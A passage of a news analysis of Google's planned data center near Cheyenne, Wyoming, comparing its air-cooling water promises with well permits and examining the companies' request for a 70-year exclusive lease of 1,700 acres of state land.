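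Google says it will need almost none of that. The data center will be air-cooled and, according to the site plan, will have "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after the first filling. Water will circulate in closed pipes and release its heat to the outside air through radiators, so very little will evaporate. At the January hearing, when Crusoe was still the developer, the applicant said that each data center would fill its system once with about as much water as 20 households use in a year, and would then use less than three households do.

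An American household uses roughly 110,000 gallons a year, which makes it possible to compare the promises with the permits:

| | Gallons per year |
|---|---|
| Continuing use promised for four buildings | under 1.3 million |
| First filling of four buildings, once only | about 9 million |
| Permanent well's limit | 315 million |
| Evaporative cooling for the whole campus, at about a liter per kilowatt-hour of computing | roughly 2.5 billion |

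The permanent well's limit is about 240 times the promised continuing use, but only about an eighth of what evaporative cooling would take, even in the low case for electricity use. The permits therefore support Google's claim that it will cool the campus with air, but they don't limit the company to the tiny amounts mentioned at the hearing.

Such a gap can have ordinary causes. Applicants tend to ask for more water than they expect to need, because getting more later takes a new application. This application also dates from January 2, before Google submitted its own design. Some of the water may be for the power plant, which the cooling promise doesn't cover. The fuel cells need no water in normal operation, but a combined-cycle plant has to replace some of the water in its boilers. If that plant also used evaporative cooling, it would need 1.1 to 1.7 billion gallons a year. All the permits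 together allow far less than that, so the plant will almost certainly use air-cooled condensers.

The first annual reports of water use are due on February 15, 2027. Measured AI expects them to replace argument about water use with figures, but they will cover a period before any data center building is running. Reports for 2028 and later will be a better test of the cooling promise. Google could also ask the state to lower the permanent well's limit, which would protect neighbors with their own wells better than a statement at a hearing.

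At an open house in Cheyenne in September, Google also promised to replenish the local watershed, McCollum reports. Companies usually keep such promises by paying for projects such as repairing leaky irrigation ditches or restoring wetlands. If Google replaces only what its data center uses, the promise will cost it little. Even then, a restored wetland may not help a ranch whose well draws on the same formation as Google's, because deep aquifers refill slowly.

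### The request for 1,700 acres of state land

The data center and the power plants occupy a 1,375-acre industrial park on private land. In July, Tallgrass bought at least 640 more acres from the same ranch. The companies now also want exclusive use of about 1,700 acres of state land in Laramie County, potentially for 70 years. The state's top elected officials were due to consider this "public closure" on December 3, according to *Wyoming state land would be closed to public* (Bleizeffer, 2026). *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reported that evening that the officials had put off the decision.

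The request covers more land than the industrial park, and a 70-year term would last until about 2096, nearly 50 years after Google's power agreements end. The companies say they need exclusive access. The land could serve as a safety and noise buffer, hold equipment such as pipes or wells, or leave room for expansion. A buffer might need only a fence, while an expansion would add turbines where modeled nitrogen dioxide is already at 99.7% of the standard.

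The decision is up to the State Board of Land Commissioners, made up of the governor, secretary of state, treasurer, auditor and superintendent of public instruction. The board manages land that Wyoming received at statehood mainly to support its schools, so it has a duty to earn money from that land, but it doesn't have to accept every offer. In an earlier dispute over an energy lease on a pronghorn migration route, a state lands official said the board has "broad discretion to lease or not lease", according to WyoFile's *Migration concerns stall Path of the Pronghorn bottleneck development*.

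The public can generally hunt, fish and walk on Wyoming's state land where there is legal access, so an exclusive lease would take that away from residents. It may also set a precedent. As recently as August, nobody had proposed a data center on any of the state's 30 million acres of public land, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026).

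The delay should not hold up the first buildings, because the county has already approved the site on private land. But it could change who decides, because Wyoming elected officials to all five of these posts in November and their terms begin in early January.

### Local support and objections

County officials have supported the project from the start. Gizmodo reports that the commissioners hope for jobs, tax revenue and long-term growth. Construction will bring thousands of jobs, but most will end around 2031, and a finished data center employs far fewer people. State officials have also been welcoming. Governor Mark Gordon issued an executive order titled "Data Centers the Wyoming Way", and Black Hills says its rules for large customers are consistent with the order.

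At the January hearing, some neighbors criticized the project and unsuccessfully urged the commissioners to reconsider, according to Jean. Secrecy may have made it harder for residents to judge the plan. The county later disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement with Crusoe, though not with Google.

A rancher who lives across from Tallgrass's CO2 compression station had a different complaint in the August exchange with Measured AI, writing that the station had gone through no permit process and that nobody living near it or the wells was happy with Tallgrass as a neighbor. The permit claim looks wrong, since Measured AI counted six state air-quality actions on the hub since June 2024. The rancher had also heard from contractors and employees that the hub would take CO2 from the data center's power plant. Measured AI could not confirm this at the time, but Google announced a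 plan of that kind three months later. People near the hub therefore have reason to want a public account of the pipeline before construction starts.

In return, Google has promised tax payments and grants for science and technology education, according to *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project* (Udinmwen, 2026). Walter wrote in Google's announcement that the investment would create thousands of jobs. Some people in Wyoming found the offer vague, according to the headline of *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’* (Merzbach, 2026). Google replied that it would invest in local education and workers but was still working out the specifics.

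That is understandable for an announcement only four days old. But the county gave up its best opportunity to ask for specifics when it approved the site plans ten months earlier. The state can still ask for them through the 1,700-acre lease. The land board could make exclusive access depend on public commitments, such as a lower limit on the permanent well or a date to start carbon capture.
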